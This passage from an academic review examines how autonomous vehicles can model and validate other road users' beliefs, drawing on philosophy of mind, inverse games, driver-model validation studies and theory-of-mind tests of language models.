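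An interpretationist starts from what the driver was in a position to learn. Dennett's working rule is to ascribe to people all the truths that matter to them and that their experience has made available. An approaching car matters to the driver and she was facing it, so the rule implies that she knew about it. Dennett thinks exceptions need a good explanation. For example, someone who has watched a person load a gun will not easily be believed if they say "I didn't know the gun was loaded". But if the driver knew about the car, she must have wanted a collision or badly misjudged the distance. If she did not know, an ordinary wish to get home explains why she pulled out, and we can also predict that she will brake in alarm when the ego vehicle sounds its horn. The second interpretation predicts more, so the interpretationist also concludes that she was unaware.

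The two accounts give different answers if the glance had some effect on her. Suppose she hesitates, pulls out anyway, and says later that she had "half noticed" something. This may be an example of what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls *in-between belief*. He defends *dispositionalism*, which identifies a belief with tendencies to act, think and feel in certain ways, and he claims that it can handle such cases while representationalism cannot. Moore and Botterill (2023) argue in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* that his revised version of dispositionalism fails. Dennett accepts that two interpretations of a person may do equally well, and that there is then no fact about which of the two beliefs she has. A strong realist would insist that there is such a fact, even if nobody can discover it.

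If Dennett is right, a few of an autonomous vehicle's estimates of what others believe will be neither right nor wrong, and better sensors would not change that. On both accounts, a belief model can still be wrong in ordinary cases.

### An argument that no check is possible

A sceptic can accept all this and still deny that anyone could find out whether a belief model is right:

1. To check a model of someone's beliefs, an observer needs access to those beliefs apart from the model.
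2. Observers have only her behaviour and her reports.
3. Many combinations of belief and goal fit the same behaviour and reports.
4. So no check is possible.

Interpretationists would reject the demand for separate access to beliefs. Dennett holds that only successful predictions can confirm that a belief exists. But interpretationists still need to choose between interpretations that have predicted equally well so far. Realists have more reason to accept the demand, just as a doctor who suspects a virus would rather test the patient's blood than rely on the symptoms.

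A person's reports alone don't establish what they believe. A driver who says after a crash that she never saw the other car may be telling the truth, misremembering, or protecting herself. Philosophers who define beliefs by their causes and effects list assertion among the typical effects, but only in conditions that favour sincerity, which an insurance claim does not provide.

Roderick Chisholm pointed out in 1957 that a person who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry and thinks that umbrellas keep rain off. Because different combinations of beliefs and goals can produce the same behaviour, an observer cannot infer a belief from behaviour without knowing the goal. Economists and machine-learning researchers face a similar problem when they infer what people want from what they choose, since several different sets of preferences can explain the same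 choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both fields, describes this as a shared foundational challenge.

The most general result comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by two things. A *reward function* $R$ gives a score to every action in every situation, according to how much she wants it. A *planner* $p$ turns those scores into a *policy* $\pi$, which specifies what she does in every situation. The planner contains her rationality and all her shortcomings. Armstrong and Mindermann count false beliefs among the shortcomings, so a driver's mistaken belief that the road is clear would be part of $p$. The observer sees only $\pi$ and has to find a pair for which

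$$p(R) = \pi$$

Every reward function passes this test, because for any $R$ there is a planner that ignores it and produces $\pi$ regardless. Among the pairs that fit everything the driver at the side road ever does are:

- a driver who wants nothing and follows a fixed rule;
- a driver who wants exactly what she does at each moment, and always gets it;
- a driver who wants the opposite of everything she does, and always picks the worst action available.

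Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out these three contrived drivers. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A short program can compute the policy from any pair that fits, so the policy is hardly more complex than the simplest such pair. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the three contrived drivers, so these are about as simple as an explanation can be. They also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex, because it has to specify many human biases and the strength of each.

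More observation does not help either, since their proof already assumes the observer knows the policy completely. The observer also needs what they call *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want. Dennett's rule that people believe the relevant truths in front of them looks like a similar assumption.

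The result therefore supports the sceptic when the observer assumes nothing about people, but it does not show how much ambiguity remains when the observer assumes, for example, that drivers want to avoid collisions and plan sensibly.

### Agents that each imagine a different game

*Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) makes much stronger assumptions. Every agent in its model plans rationally, and the observer knows everything about each agent except what that agent wants and what it thinks the others want.

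An inverse game works back from observed behaviour to the goals behind it. Most existing methods, which Khan and colleagues call level-1, assume that the agents know one another's goals and only the observer does not. Their own method, level-2, drops this assumption. They have in mind an outside observer, such as a city regulator studying traffic. In their model, behaviour arises as follows:

1. Each agent $i$ has a goal, $\theta^{i,i}$, and an estimate $\theta^{i,j}$ of the goal of every other agent $j$. Together these make up $\Theta^i$.
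2. The agent uses $\Theta^i$ to set up an imagined game and solves it for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of plans in which no agent could do better by changing only its own plan.
3. It carries out its own part of that solution. The other parts are its predictions of what the others will do.
4. The movements on the road combine one part from each agent's solution, and these may not fit together.

The observer works backward from the recorded movements to infer each agent's goal and estimates. It tries values for these, computes the movements they would produce, and compares those with the recorded ones. The difference is called the *loss*. The observer reduces the loss by gradient descent, which means repeatedly adjusting the values in whichever direction lowers it.

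Each agent holds a first-order belief about what another agent wants, and the observer holds a second-order belief about that belief. Despite the name, this differs from the level-k scheme, in which drivers rank one another by depth of reasoning. A car can be wrong about where its neighbour is heading, but in the game it imagines, it assumes that the neighbour knows its goal. It therefore cannot model the neighbour as mistaken about that goal.

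### What assuming shared knowledge costs

Khan and colleagues derive limits on the loss of a level-1 method for *linear-quadratic* games, in which motion follows linear equations and the penalties are quadratic. The equilibrium of such a game is the solution of a set of linear equations, and a matrix $M$ holds their coefficients. Let $M_i$ be the matrix for the game that agent $i$ imagines, $z_i$ the solution of that game, and $M_*$ the matrix for the game with everybody's true goals. If the observer sees every action without noise, the smallest loss $L$ that a level-1 method can reach satisfies

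$$L \;\le\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left(\frac{\sigma_{\max}(M_i - M_*)}{\sigma_{\min}(M_*)}\,\lVert z_i\rVert\right)^2$$

Here $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest factors by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The numerator measures how far agent $i$'s imagined game differs from the real one. A small denominator means the real equilibrium can shift a lot when the game changes slightly. If all the agents are right about one another, the numerators are zero and assuming shared knowledge causes no error.

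The paper also gives a lower bound:

$$L \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left(\frac{\lVert E_i\,(M_i - \check{M})\,z_i\rVert}{\sigma_{\max}(\check{M})}\right)^2$$

where $\check{M}$ is a kind of average of the imagined games and $E_i$ picks out agent $i$'s own actions. Khan and colleagues take this to mean that a level-1 method must fit badly when the agents imagine very different games. Their proof does not establish that. It finds the best shared game by averaging the agents' complete solutions, but the loss scores each agent only on its own actions. A shared game therefore has to match only a part of each solution, and sometimes it can do so exactly.

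In a simple example, Anna stands at position 0 on a line and Ben at position 2. Anna wants to end up near Ben but dislikes walking, so she chooses her final position $a$ to minimise $\frac{1}{2}(a-b)^2 + \frac{1}{2}a^2$, where $b$ is where she expects Ben to finish. Ben is happy at 2 and stays there, but Anna wrongly thinks he wants to come towards her and will reach 1, so she walks to 0.5. An observer who assumes that she knows Ben's goal will set $b$ to 2, and will then conclude from her stopping at 0.5 that she cares only a third as much about being near him as she really does. The observer's model fits her movement with zero loss even though it is wrong about what she wants.

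Disagreement between agents therefore doesn't always affect how well a level-1 method fits, but it often does. In linear-quadratic games that Khan and colleagues simulated, the level-1 method did significantly worse as the agents' estimates of each other diverged, while the level-2 method coped with larger differences. But the best fit from a level-2 method can never be worse than the best fit from a level-1 method, because shared knowledge is the special case in which all the imagined games are the same. A better fit is therefore not enough to show that the level-2 method has found the agents' real beliefs.

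Finding the best fit is also difficult, because the loss is not *convex*. On a convex surface, the loss halfway between two guesses is never more than the average of the losses at those guesses, so an observer who keeps going downhill cannot get stuck in the wrong valley. Khan and colleagues disprove convexity with a two-agent example. The matrix that describes agent 1's goal is really

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.1 & 0\\ 0 & 0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

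and the observer considers two wrong guesses:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.8\\ -0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The guess on the left has a loss of 0.0612 and the one on the right 0.6025, for an average of about 0.332. The guess halfway between them has a higher loss, 0.4041, so the loss is not convex. All the other quantities, including what each agent thinks the other wants, stay at their true values, so this problem arises even before the observer has to work out anyone's beliefs. The loss rises from the left guess to the midpoint and again to the right guess, so the example does not show two valleys, but a non-convex loss can have them.

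### Two cars that want the same lane

Khan and colleagues then simulated a lane change on a two-lane road 4 metres wide. One car's goal is to stay in the top lane, where it starts, and the other's is to move up from the bottom lane. Both therefore have the same target line, 1 metre from the road's upper edge, but they must keep at least 2 metres apart. Each car plans 1.5 seconds ahead and replans every 0.3 seconds.

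The researchers ran 64 versions, varying only where each car believed the other was heading. When both cars were right, the lane change was safe. With moderate errors it could still succeed, though some manoeuvres were aggressive. Larger errors often produced a deadlock, in which the cars drove on side by side and neither made room. In intermediate cases, some pairs got stuck for a while and then resolved the deadlock. Because the cars' actual goals were the same in every run, the deadlocks came from false beliefs about those goals.

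An observer who assumes shared knowledge could easily misread a deadlock as two cars that both want to stay in their own lanes. The level-2 method can represent the true explanation, but it did not find it at first. In a run that began with a deadlock and ended in a lane change, the observer received each car's position with an error of about 10 centimetres. It started from the guess that every target lay at 2 metres, the line between the lanes, and its early estimates were still close to that. It therefore wrongly concluded that the cars were deadlocked because each thought the other was heading for the middle of the road. Khan and colleagues point out that a non-convex problem can be expected to have several such local solutions. The starting guess may also have contributed, because the search began at the wrong answer.

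Once the car in the bottom lane began to move up, the observer's estimate of that car's belief quickly became correct. Its estimate of the other car's belief moved towards the correct value, that the first car was heading for the bottom lane, but never reached it. By then the cars had separated, and the car in the top lane would have driven the same way wherever it thought the other was going. Changing the estimate no longer changed the predicted movements, so further data could not improve it.

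This is a concrete example of the sceptic's worry. The belief existed, because the researchers had set it themselves, but the later behaviour contained almost no information about it because the observer saw no situation in which it made a difference. An interpretationist can still accept that the car had the belief, since it would affect the car's driving again if the two drew close.

The agents in these simulations also followed the rules that the observer used to interpret them. Real drivers may not solve any game, in which case the method would attribute the effects of some other habit to a belief about goals.

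### What the sceptic leaves out

Observers can infer what a person believes from what has reached her senses, as well as from her behaviour and reports. This is evidence from a belief's causes rather than its effects. If a van stands between two cars, an engineer can establish from their positions that neither driver can see the other, without watching what either does next. Such evidence is stronger when it suggests that a driver is unaware of something than when it suggests that she is aware of it. A driver behind a van almost certainly cannot see the ego vehicle, though she may have heard it or seen it earlier. A driver with a clear view has probably seen it, but she may have missed it, like the driver who glanced without registering anything.

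Inferring "she was unaware" from "her view was blocked" does assume something about belief, as the sceptic can point out, but the assumption is about people in general. Researchers can test it on many people in many settings, without having to adjust it to fit the driver whose belief is in question.

Experiments go further by testing whether a belief model has the right rule connecting sight, belief and action, although they do not reveal what any one person believed. Suppose researchers send drivers on the same errand through the same junction, and toss a coin each time to decide whether a parked van will block the view. The two groups will then be equally hurried and cautious, on average. If more drivers pull out in front of an approaching car when the van is there, their goals cannot explain the difference, so the van must have changed what they knew.

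An observer can also infer more about an agent's beliefs from its choices when the agent's goal is known. Rawat and Rust's example is chess, where everyone knows that a player wants to win and would rather draw than lose. A player who puts her queen where a pawn can take it, with nothing in return, has very probably not noticed the pawn.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how much an observer can learn about an AI system's beliefs from its behaviour. The paper studies systems that choose whatever their internal model of the world predicts will score best, and defines a system's beliefs as the probabilities that this model implies. The observer knows how choices are scored and can assume that the system correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in its usual environment. In the main example, a medical system chooses between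 two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also influences. The observer wants to know which treatment the system would choose for patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed value.

Two internal models agree on everything in the original data but disagree about these patients. In one, treatment A succeeds in 20 per cent of them and treatment B in 80 per cent; in the other, A succeeds in 80 per cent and B in 40 per cent. The observer cannot tell which model the system has learned. B's expected advantage over A under the system's model could in principle lie anywhere from −1 to 1. The data restrict it to between −0.4 and 0.8, but that range includes both negative and positive values, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment as the one the system prefers.

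Bellot and colleagues prove that experiments in additional environments can tighten such limits, provided that the system also predicts correctly there. They find two situations in which the observer learns nothing from watching the system. In one, the system learns that something about patients' blood pressure has changed but not how. In the other, the observer knows nothing about how the recorded score relates to the system's actual goal. The second supports the sceptic's point that behaviour is uninformative about beliefs when goals are completely unknown. An observer who partly knows the goal can still learn something. If a good recorded outcome is at least 90 per cent likely to count as good by the system's own standard, the limits are wider than before but still exclude part of the original range.

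New situations can also help distinguish between explanations that fit past behavior equally well. For example, a horn is more likely to stop the creeping driver from the previous section if she has not seen the ego vehicle than if she has seen it and is in a hurry. A prediction written down before the horn sounds is a better test than an explanation written afterwards, because the prediction can fail.

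Economists rely on the same distinction, which Rawat and Rust describe as one between models that only summarise behaviour and models that try to recover the preferences behind it. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, with little variation, so past data cannot show directly what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used the estimates to calculate how they would respond to other rates. Such a calculation can be wrong, but it gives a definite prediction about conditions that nobody has observed.

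Armstrong and Mindermann's contrived drivers pass the horn test only if the observer already knows the driver's complete policy, including her response to horns, and then there is nothing left to predict. An observer who has only seen her creep forward cannot predict her response to a horn by assuming she "wants exactly what she does", because nobody has yet seen what she does when it sounds. The observer has to wait for her response and add it to the explanation afterwards, much as with Dennett's lectern.

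The sceptic's conclusion is therefore too strong. Evidence about what a person could see, her goals and her responses to new situations can count for or against a model of her beliefs. Interpreting that evidence requires assumptions about how people perceive and plan, and it may still be consistent with two explanations of what a particular driver did at a particular moment.

### Three kinds of accuracy

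When designers call a belief model accurate, they may mean one of three things:

- *Accuracy about behaviour*: the forecasts that follow from the model match what people do.
- *Accuracy about belief*: the model's representation of what people believe matches what they do believe.
- *Calibration*: the model's probabilities match how often it is right. Among all the drivers to whom it gives a probability of 0.7 of not having seen the ego vehicle, about 70 per cent have not seen it.

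The three can differ even in a simple hypothetical case with 100 drivers at the side road. Forty have not noticed the ego vehicle, and they all creep forward and pull out. Of the 60 who have noticed it, 20 are in a hurry and also creep forward and pull out, while the other 40 keep still and wait. The table compares four models, each of which makes a forecast before anyone pulls out.

| What the model does | Correct forecasts out of 100 | Correct best guesses about who has noticed | Calibrated about who has noticed? |
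|---|---|---|---|
| Treats everyone who creeps as certainly unaware and everyone else as aware | 100 | 80 | No. It is certain about 60 creeping drivers and right about 40 |
| Gives each creeping driver a probability of two-thirds of being unaware, and everyone else zero | 100 | 80 | Yes |
| Ignores creeping, gives everyone a probability of 0.4 of being unaware, and forecasts that everyone will pull out | 60 | 60 | Yes |
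| Knows exactly who has noticed, but assumes that aware drivers always wait | 80 | 100 | Yes |

The model that represents everyone's beliefs correctly makes worse forecasts than the two that are wrong about the beliefs of 20 drivers, because it is wrong about what hurried people do. The model that gives everyone the same probability is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish between drivers. A record of who pulled out would not separate the first two models, although only the second allows for the possibility that a creeping driver has seen the ego vehicle and may ignore its horn.

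An interpretationist would not treat the perfect forecasts in the first row as proof that the first model is right about the drivers' beliefs either. On Dennett's account, the right interpretation has to work across the whole pattern of a person's behaviour. The first model would start to fail as soon as the ego vehicle used its horn or the drivers described what they had seen.

Engineers can fill in the forecast column from a video of the junction, but for the other two columns they need a record of what each driver had noticed. The designers of a software agent can set its beliefs or read them out, as Khan and colleagues did in simulation. With human drivers, researchers have to find a measurable proxy for the belief.

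## Checking belief models against people and software agents

To check a belief model against human road users, researchers have to record something that usually accompanies belief, such as where people look or what they say when asked. Each of these substitutes has a typical error, and a model that shares that error will score higher than it should.

### What researchers record in place of a belief

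An eye tracker records where a driver's eyes point, but she can look straight at the ego vehicle without noticing it, which crash researchers call "looked but failed to see". Like data on blocked lines of sight, gaze recordings are therefore better evidence that a driver was unaware of the vehicle than that she was aware of it.

Researchers who use gaze data also have to define what counts as looking. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, tracked drivers' eyes in a simulated motorway merge. They counted a driver as checking on the other car if her gaze reached it or turned more than 50 degrees to the side, because drivers sometimes looked only roughly in its direction. They interpreted longer looking as a sign of higher mental workload. The designer of a belief model might interpret it as evidence that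 the driver knew what the other car was doing, but she may have kept looking because she could not tell.

Researchers can measure people's beliefs more directly by asking about them. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), they freeze a simulation at a random moment and question the participant about it. The engineer Mica Endsley, who developed SAGAT, defines situation awareness as perceiving what is in the scene, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. Researchers can detect a false belief by asking "Is there a car on your left?" and comparing the answer with the car positions in the simulator. If they ask "Will it let you in?", the answer is the kind of expectation that an ego vehicle's second-order belief is about.

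The main error in SAGAT comes from the interruption. When asked about the car on her left, a driver who had not thought about it may work out an answer on the spot. Once she knows what the researchers ask about, she may also watch for it more carefully than she normally would. Scarì and colleagues call the method invasive and think it may not suit continuous tasks such as driving. Researchers also cannot use it at a real junction, because they cannot freeze the traffic.

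Researchers can avoid the interruption by asking afterwards. In the Situational Awareness Rating Technique, for example, participants rate their own awareness in a questionnaire. But a driver who never saw a cyclist has no reason to give herself a low rating. Memory also fades, and the wording of a question can suggest an answer. When Scarì and colleagues asked whether cars of different colours had behaved differently, 13 of their 20 participants said yes. The researchers acknowledge that the question may have drawn attention to differences.

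Letting people talk freely avoids leading questions but misses much of what they think. In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, participants described driving scenes relayed by video. They often reported what other vehicles were doing but rarely said why, for example that a driver was slowing down to look for an address. Such explanations made up only 3 per cent of comments in one category and 2 per cent in another. A researcher who took silence to mean that a participant had no view of the other driver's mind would probably be wrong most of the time.

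Onlookers can label recordings of real traffic, for example by judging whether a pedestrian has seen an approaching car. They have to rely on head turns, speed and position, which is much the same evidence that a belief model uses. If the model's outputs match their labels, it infers beliefs as people do, and it may repeat their mistakes. The correlations that Baker and colleagues reported for the food-truck model also measure agreement with onlookers' judgments.

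Onlookers also tend to know more than the agents whose beliefs they are judging. Gurney (2026) points out in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* that people's own knowledge often biases them when they take the perspective of someone less informed. An onlooker who sees the cyclist through a camera above the junction may therefore overestimate how many drivers saw him.

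The remaining substitute is natural driving data, which researchers collect by filming ordinary traffic from drones or fixed cameras. The drivers do not know anyone is filming them, so they have no reason to behave differently. But the data include only positions and speeds, not beliefs. Researchers can use them to check whether a model's forecasts are wrong, but not to tell whether the model misjudged what drivers had seen, what they wanted or how they drive.

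### A driver model meets real traffic

Even that limited check is uncommon. Many planners for autonomous vehicles are *interaction-aware controllers*, which use a model of human drivers to predict how people will respond to the vehicle's movements. In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) found that researchers usually demonstrated these controllers in simple simulations. The simulated humans often followed driver models that nobody had compared with real driving either. In other demonstrations, people steered a car seen from above, as in a video game, with no sense of danger or motion.

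The three Delft researchers proposed checking the driver model before anyone puts the controller in a car. Their workflow has three steps:

1. *Select natural data.* Choose recordings made without the drivers' knowledge, and automatically extract every example of a situation the controller has to handle, such as all lane changes. Picking examples by hand would remove some of the variety that the model needs to cope with.
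2. *Check which manoeuvre the model predicts.* Sort each prediction into one category, such as changing lanes, following the car ahead, colliding or leaving the road. Compare it with what the human did.
3. *Check how the model carries it out.* For manoeuvres that people do perform, compare timing and safety margins with theirs, using measures from research on human driving. Collisions drop out at this stage, because it does not matter how realistically a model performs a crash that no driver had.

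Researchers often score a model by the average distance between its predicted path and the real one, but this score can miss errors that the second step finds. Suppose a driver overtakes with 40 centimetres between her car and the one beside it. If a model places her half a metre too close to the other car, it has predicted a collision, even though half a metre is a small error on a lane 4 metres wide. Another model might correctly predict that she overtakes safely but place her 10 metres too far back, and its distance error would be 20 times larger.

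Siebinga and colleagues tried the workflow on a driver model they replicated from an influential controller by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues. The model assumes that a driver picks whatever action earns the highest total reward over a short period. The driver earns reward for keeping a preferred speed, staying near the middle of a lane, staying on the road and keeping away from other cars. A method called *inverse reinforcement learning* estimates from a recorded drive how much weight the driver gives each of these.

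The researchers extracted 5,581 single lane changes to the left from drone recordings of German motorways. They left out changes to the right, which drivers in Germany often make only because the law requires them to use the right-hand lane when it is free. The model's reward includes no such rule. They fitted a separate set of weights to each lane change, but the fitting failed for 2,302 of them.

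That left 3,279 simulated drivers. Each was tested in the situation its weights had been fitted to and was given the exact future paths of the surrounding cars, which made the test very easy. Every human in these recordings had changed lanes, but only 40.2 per cent of the simulated drivers did so without crashing or leaving the road. 26.7 per cent collided with another vehicle, 18.1 per cent stayed in their lane behind another car, and 15.0 per cent drove off the road. If the failed fits count as failures, the model reproduced 24 per cent of the original lane changes.

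Even in correct lane changes, the simulated drivers crossed the line later than people did, at an average of roughly 2 seconds from hitting the car ahead at current speeds, compared with roughly 5 seconds for people. Simulated drivers that stayed in their lane tended to tailgate, whereas people following a car let the gap vary around a preferred distance.

The researchers traced many of the collisions to the reward term for keeping away from other cars. This term penalises driving within a fixed-size region around each car, which people often enter when they change lanes in traffic. The fitting method can account for this only by giving the term a low weight, as if the driver cared little about collisions. The simulated driver then has little reason to brake and no reason to leave its lane, because the left lane still carries a penalty, so it runs into the car ahead. The model also plans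 only a fifth of a second ahead, so it cannot represent someone who squeezes into a slow left lane now to pass a truck later.

This is the problem from the previous section in real data. The model contained a false assumption about how drivers judge closeness, so fitting it produced a false conclusion about what they want. Siebinga and colleagues point out that more data per driver would probably not fix this, because the form of the reward is wrong. The study shows that an ego vehicle could correctly model what a driver has seen and still predict her badly. It does not test a belief model, since the simulated drivers had complete information about the traffic around them. The researchers did not run the controller, so they could not say how much of this error it would tolerate.

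### What drivers notice about the vehicle

Scarì and colleagues, whose paper comes from the same Delft group, turned to the other side of the interaction. Their framework sorts measures of a controller into four domains:

- *effect*, such as whether human drivers feel safe;
- *perception*, such as whether they find the vehicle predictable;
- *effort*, such as how much attention it demands from them;
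- *ability*, such as how often it merges without a collision.

Most controller papers, they argue, report only the last.

To try out the framework, the researchers used a controller from Sadigh's group with adjusted settings. Ten pairs of participants wore virtual-reality headsets and drove through a merge 40 times each, sometimes on the motorway and sometimes on the slip road. The researchers told participants they would meet only each other, but in half the trials the other car was autonomous.

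The controller did fairly well on the usual measures. Collisions occurred in 3 per cent of trials with the autonomous car and about 1 per cent of trials between humans, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, participants spent significantly longer looking at the autonomous car and felt unsafe more often when the merge was over. Several described the car's behaviour as unpredictable or aggressive. Their headsets showed no rear-view mirrors, so they had to turn their heads to check on the other car. This may have changed how they looked around, though it applied in both kinds of trial.

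These findings suggest that participants had trouble forming expectations about the autonomous car. They do not show what those expectations were. They also do not show whether the controller's driver model predicted the participants correctly, because people can find a car hard to predict even when its model of them is accurate.

The deception suggests another way to obtain ground truth about what people believe. The researchers planted a false belief, that the other participant was driving every car, so they knew in advance what most participants would think. A belief model could be scored against a planted belief like this one. The method works only if participants believe the deception, and many in this study were students or researchers familiar with autonomous vehicles, who may have doubted it. The questionnaire did not ask who they thought had been driving.

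### Asking people what they expect a robot to do

*Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate How Humans Predict a Robot will Behave* (Parekh, Bramblett and colleagues, 2024) compared a model of people's expectations with the expectations people stated. Suppose an autonomous car is about to change lanes, and the driver alongside expects it to stay in its lane. If the car can form a second-order belief, an estimate of what she expects, it can wait or signal more clearly.

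The researchers suspected that people predict broad patterns, such as "it is merging", rather than each change of speed or steering. They therefore trained a neural network to compress the recent movements of both agents into one of a few codes. For example, three slots that can each take two values give $2^3 = 8$ codes. A second part of the network uses the code and the agents' current positions to predict the robot's next moves. In a simulated motorway scene, the codes came to represent merging left, merging right and going straight, although nobody had labelled these manoeuvres. The researchers compared this network with a *variational autoencoder*, a similar network that can make finer distinctions because it can use a continuous range of codes.

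Twenty-two people took part online. In each trial they watched four complete interactions between a robot and a human, then the beginning of another, and predicted the robot's next three moves from five different starting points. Each person completed ten trials for the motorway and ten for a course with obstacles. The model with few codes matched their predictions significantly better than the competing model in both settings.

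This is better evidence about belief than most of the substitutes, because a person's stated prediction of a robot's movement is close to the expectation that the model is meant to estimate. But the participants were onlookers with nothing at stake, and the task made them form predictions they might not have formed while driving. The score also compares only the directions of predicted movements, not their size. Someone who expects the car to brake in its lane would therefore match a model that predicts it will keep its speed, even though that difference often matters at a junction.

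Parekh and colleagues also tested both models on recorded traffic at roundabouts and intersections, and the model with few codes again had the lower error. In this test, however, they scored the models against what the vehicles did next, because the recordings contain no predictions by nearby drivers. The result is therefore evidence only about behaviour, though the researchers treat it as further support for their hypothesis about human expectations. People's predictions are sometimes wrong, and a good model of those predictions should make the same mistakes.

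### Whether a theory of mind explains how people behave on the road

If road users reason about each other's minds, models that include such reasoning should reproduce their behaviour better than models that leave it out. Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road*, tested this with five habits that earlier studies had observed when drivers and pedestrians meet:

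- Drivers who give way brake harder than necessary and stop short, which encourages the pedestrian to cross.
- Drivers who do not give way speed up.
- Pedestrians hesitate before crossing in front of a car that is giving way.
- They also hesitate before crossing a gap in front of a car that is not.
- They often start to cross before a car that is giving way has stopped.

The simplest version of the model looks half a second ahead. It rewards progress and penalises discomfort, collision courses and breaches of priority rules. This was enough to reproduce the pedestrians' hesitation in front of a yielding car and their early start.

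The researchers then added a theory of mind, in which each agent estimates whether the other intends to go first. The estimate can draw on how the other is moving, what would be best for the other, or both. Some of these versions also reproduced the hesitation at gaps, but none reproduced the drivers' speeding up or stopping short.

The simulated driver began stopping short once it could also weigh rewards further into the future. With a half-second horizon, its braking seemed to make no difference to what the pedestrian would do. A longer horizon let it predict that braking harder would make crossing more attractive to the pedestrian, who would then start sooner and leave the driver with less time to wait. The simulated driver also sped up, though more weakly than real drivers do. A theory of mind was not enough by itself to reproduce all five habits, but the only version that did so included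 one.

That version also needed random error in what each agent perceives, because without it the simulated pedestrians that considered the longer term no longer hesitated at gaps. A pedestrian who slightly misjudges a car's arrival time loses little if the car is later than expected but a great deal if it is earlier, so slowing down is safer. This complicates inferring beliefs from movement. Pedestrians hesitated in some versions of the model because they were unsure what the driver intended, and in others because they were unsure how far away the car was. An ego vehicle that sees a real pedestrian slow down would have to distinguish between these two causes.

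The model did well on two sets of human data that the researchers had not used to fit it. In one, 60 people in a virtual-reality laboratory decided when to cross in front of approaching cars, over 7,200 trials. Many crossed early or waited until a yielding car had nearly stopped, and few crossed in between. Only versions of the model that both filtered noisy perceptions and accumulated evidence before acting predicted this pattern. In the other, 32 pairs of people met as driver and pedestrian in linked simulators, a total of 1,280 times. The model predicted well how often each went first at different timings, with and without a zebra crossing.

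Markkula and colleagues caution that a different theory might fit equally well, in which people follow learned rules of thumb without predicting anyone's actions. In their later paper on merging, Siebinga and colleagues agree at least that simple rational models will not suffice. The theory of mind here concerns intentions. The simulated agents may misjudge each other's position and speed, but each always knows that the other is there. The results therefore support modelling what road users think others will do, but do not show how well any model can identify a pedestrian who has not seen the car.

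### Agents whose beliefs a researcher can set

Gurney argues that researchers should score a theory of mind by the accuracy of its beliefs about others, because behaviour is an "unreliable proxy" for it. Someone can understand another agent perfectly and still act out of habit or emotion. The argument is theoretical, and this score is hard to compute for human drivers. Researchers can often compute it for software agents, because they decide what an agent sees and can store every message it receives.

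The simplest method is to use a story that establishes what a character believes. In the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists devised for children, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to her own box. When Sally returns, the child has to say where she will look for the marble. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the marble move. Sally is fictional, so she has no hidden thoughts that could make this answer wrong.

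Language models began to do well on such stories several years ago, and by 2024 GPT-4 was solving 75 per cent of the tasks in one set. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the classic stories and their answers are all over the internet, so a model may have learned them in training. One remedy is to change a story slightly so that the false belief disappears. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classic story in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly expects chocolate. In 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman altered tasks like this one so that the person was no longer deceived, but the models of the time often answered as if the person still was.

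*Doing Things with Words* (2025) notes that language models usually process the whole text of a story and so have "omniscient knowledge" of it. If a character's belief is true, a correct answer about that belief may reflect only what the model itself knows. Only a false belief can show whether the model distinguishes the character's belief from its own knowledge. Similarly, testers can tell whether an ego vehicle assumes that everyone shares its view only when another agent's beliefs about the road differ from the vehicle's.

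More recent results are harder to explain as memorisation of stories. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites an experiment by Trott and colleagues with 41 open-weight models, in which larger models were more sensitive to what characters could be expected to know. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) had 28 models play a new game that required them to act on a belief instead of describing it.

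In Ackerman's game, characters move objects between containers and walk in and out of a room. The model is then told which character will have to name the contents of one container. A correct answer earns that character's team a point. Before the answer, the model can give up half a point to tell someone what is in the container or to ask someone else, or it can pass without losing anything. If its teammate left before a ball in the container was swapped for a banana, the model should tell him what is there now, but if he watched the swap, telling him wastes half a point.

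When the models had to choose immediately, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, while the most recent ones matched or beat the ten human players at judging what others knew. When they could write out their reasoning first, the best models were nearly perfect on every task. Accuracy fell when stories had more changes in what characters knew or believed. For models that chose immediately, extra events that changed nobody's knowledge had little consistent effect. This pattern would be expected if the models track beliefs, and it is hard to explain by familiar wording alone.

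The models had more trouble recognising when they themselves lacked information. Without written reasoning, none did notably better than chance at working out that the contents might have changed after it left the room and that it should ask. An autonomous vehicle behind a parked van faces a similar problem, since it has to allow for the possibility that other drivers know about a pedestrian it cannot see.

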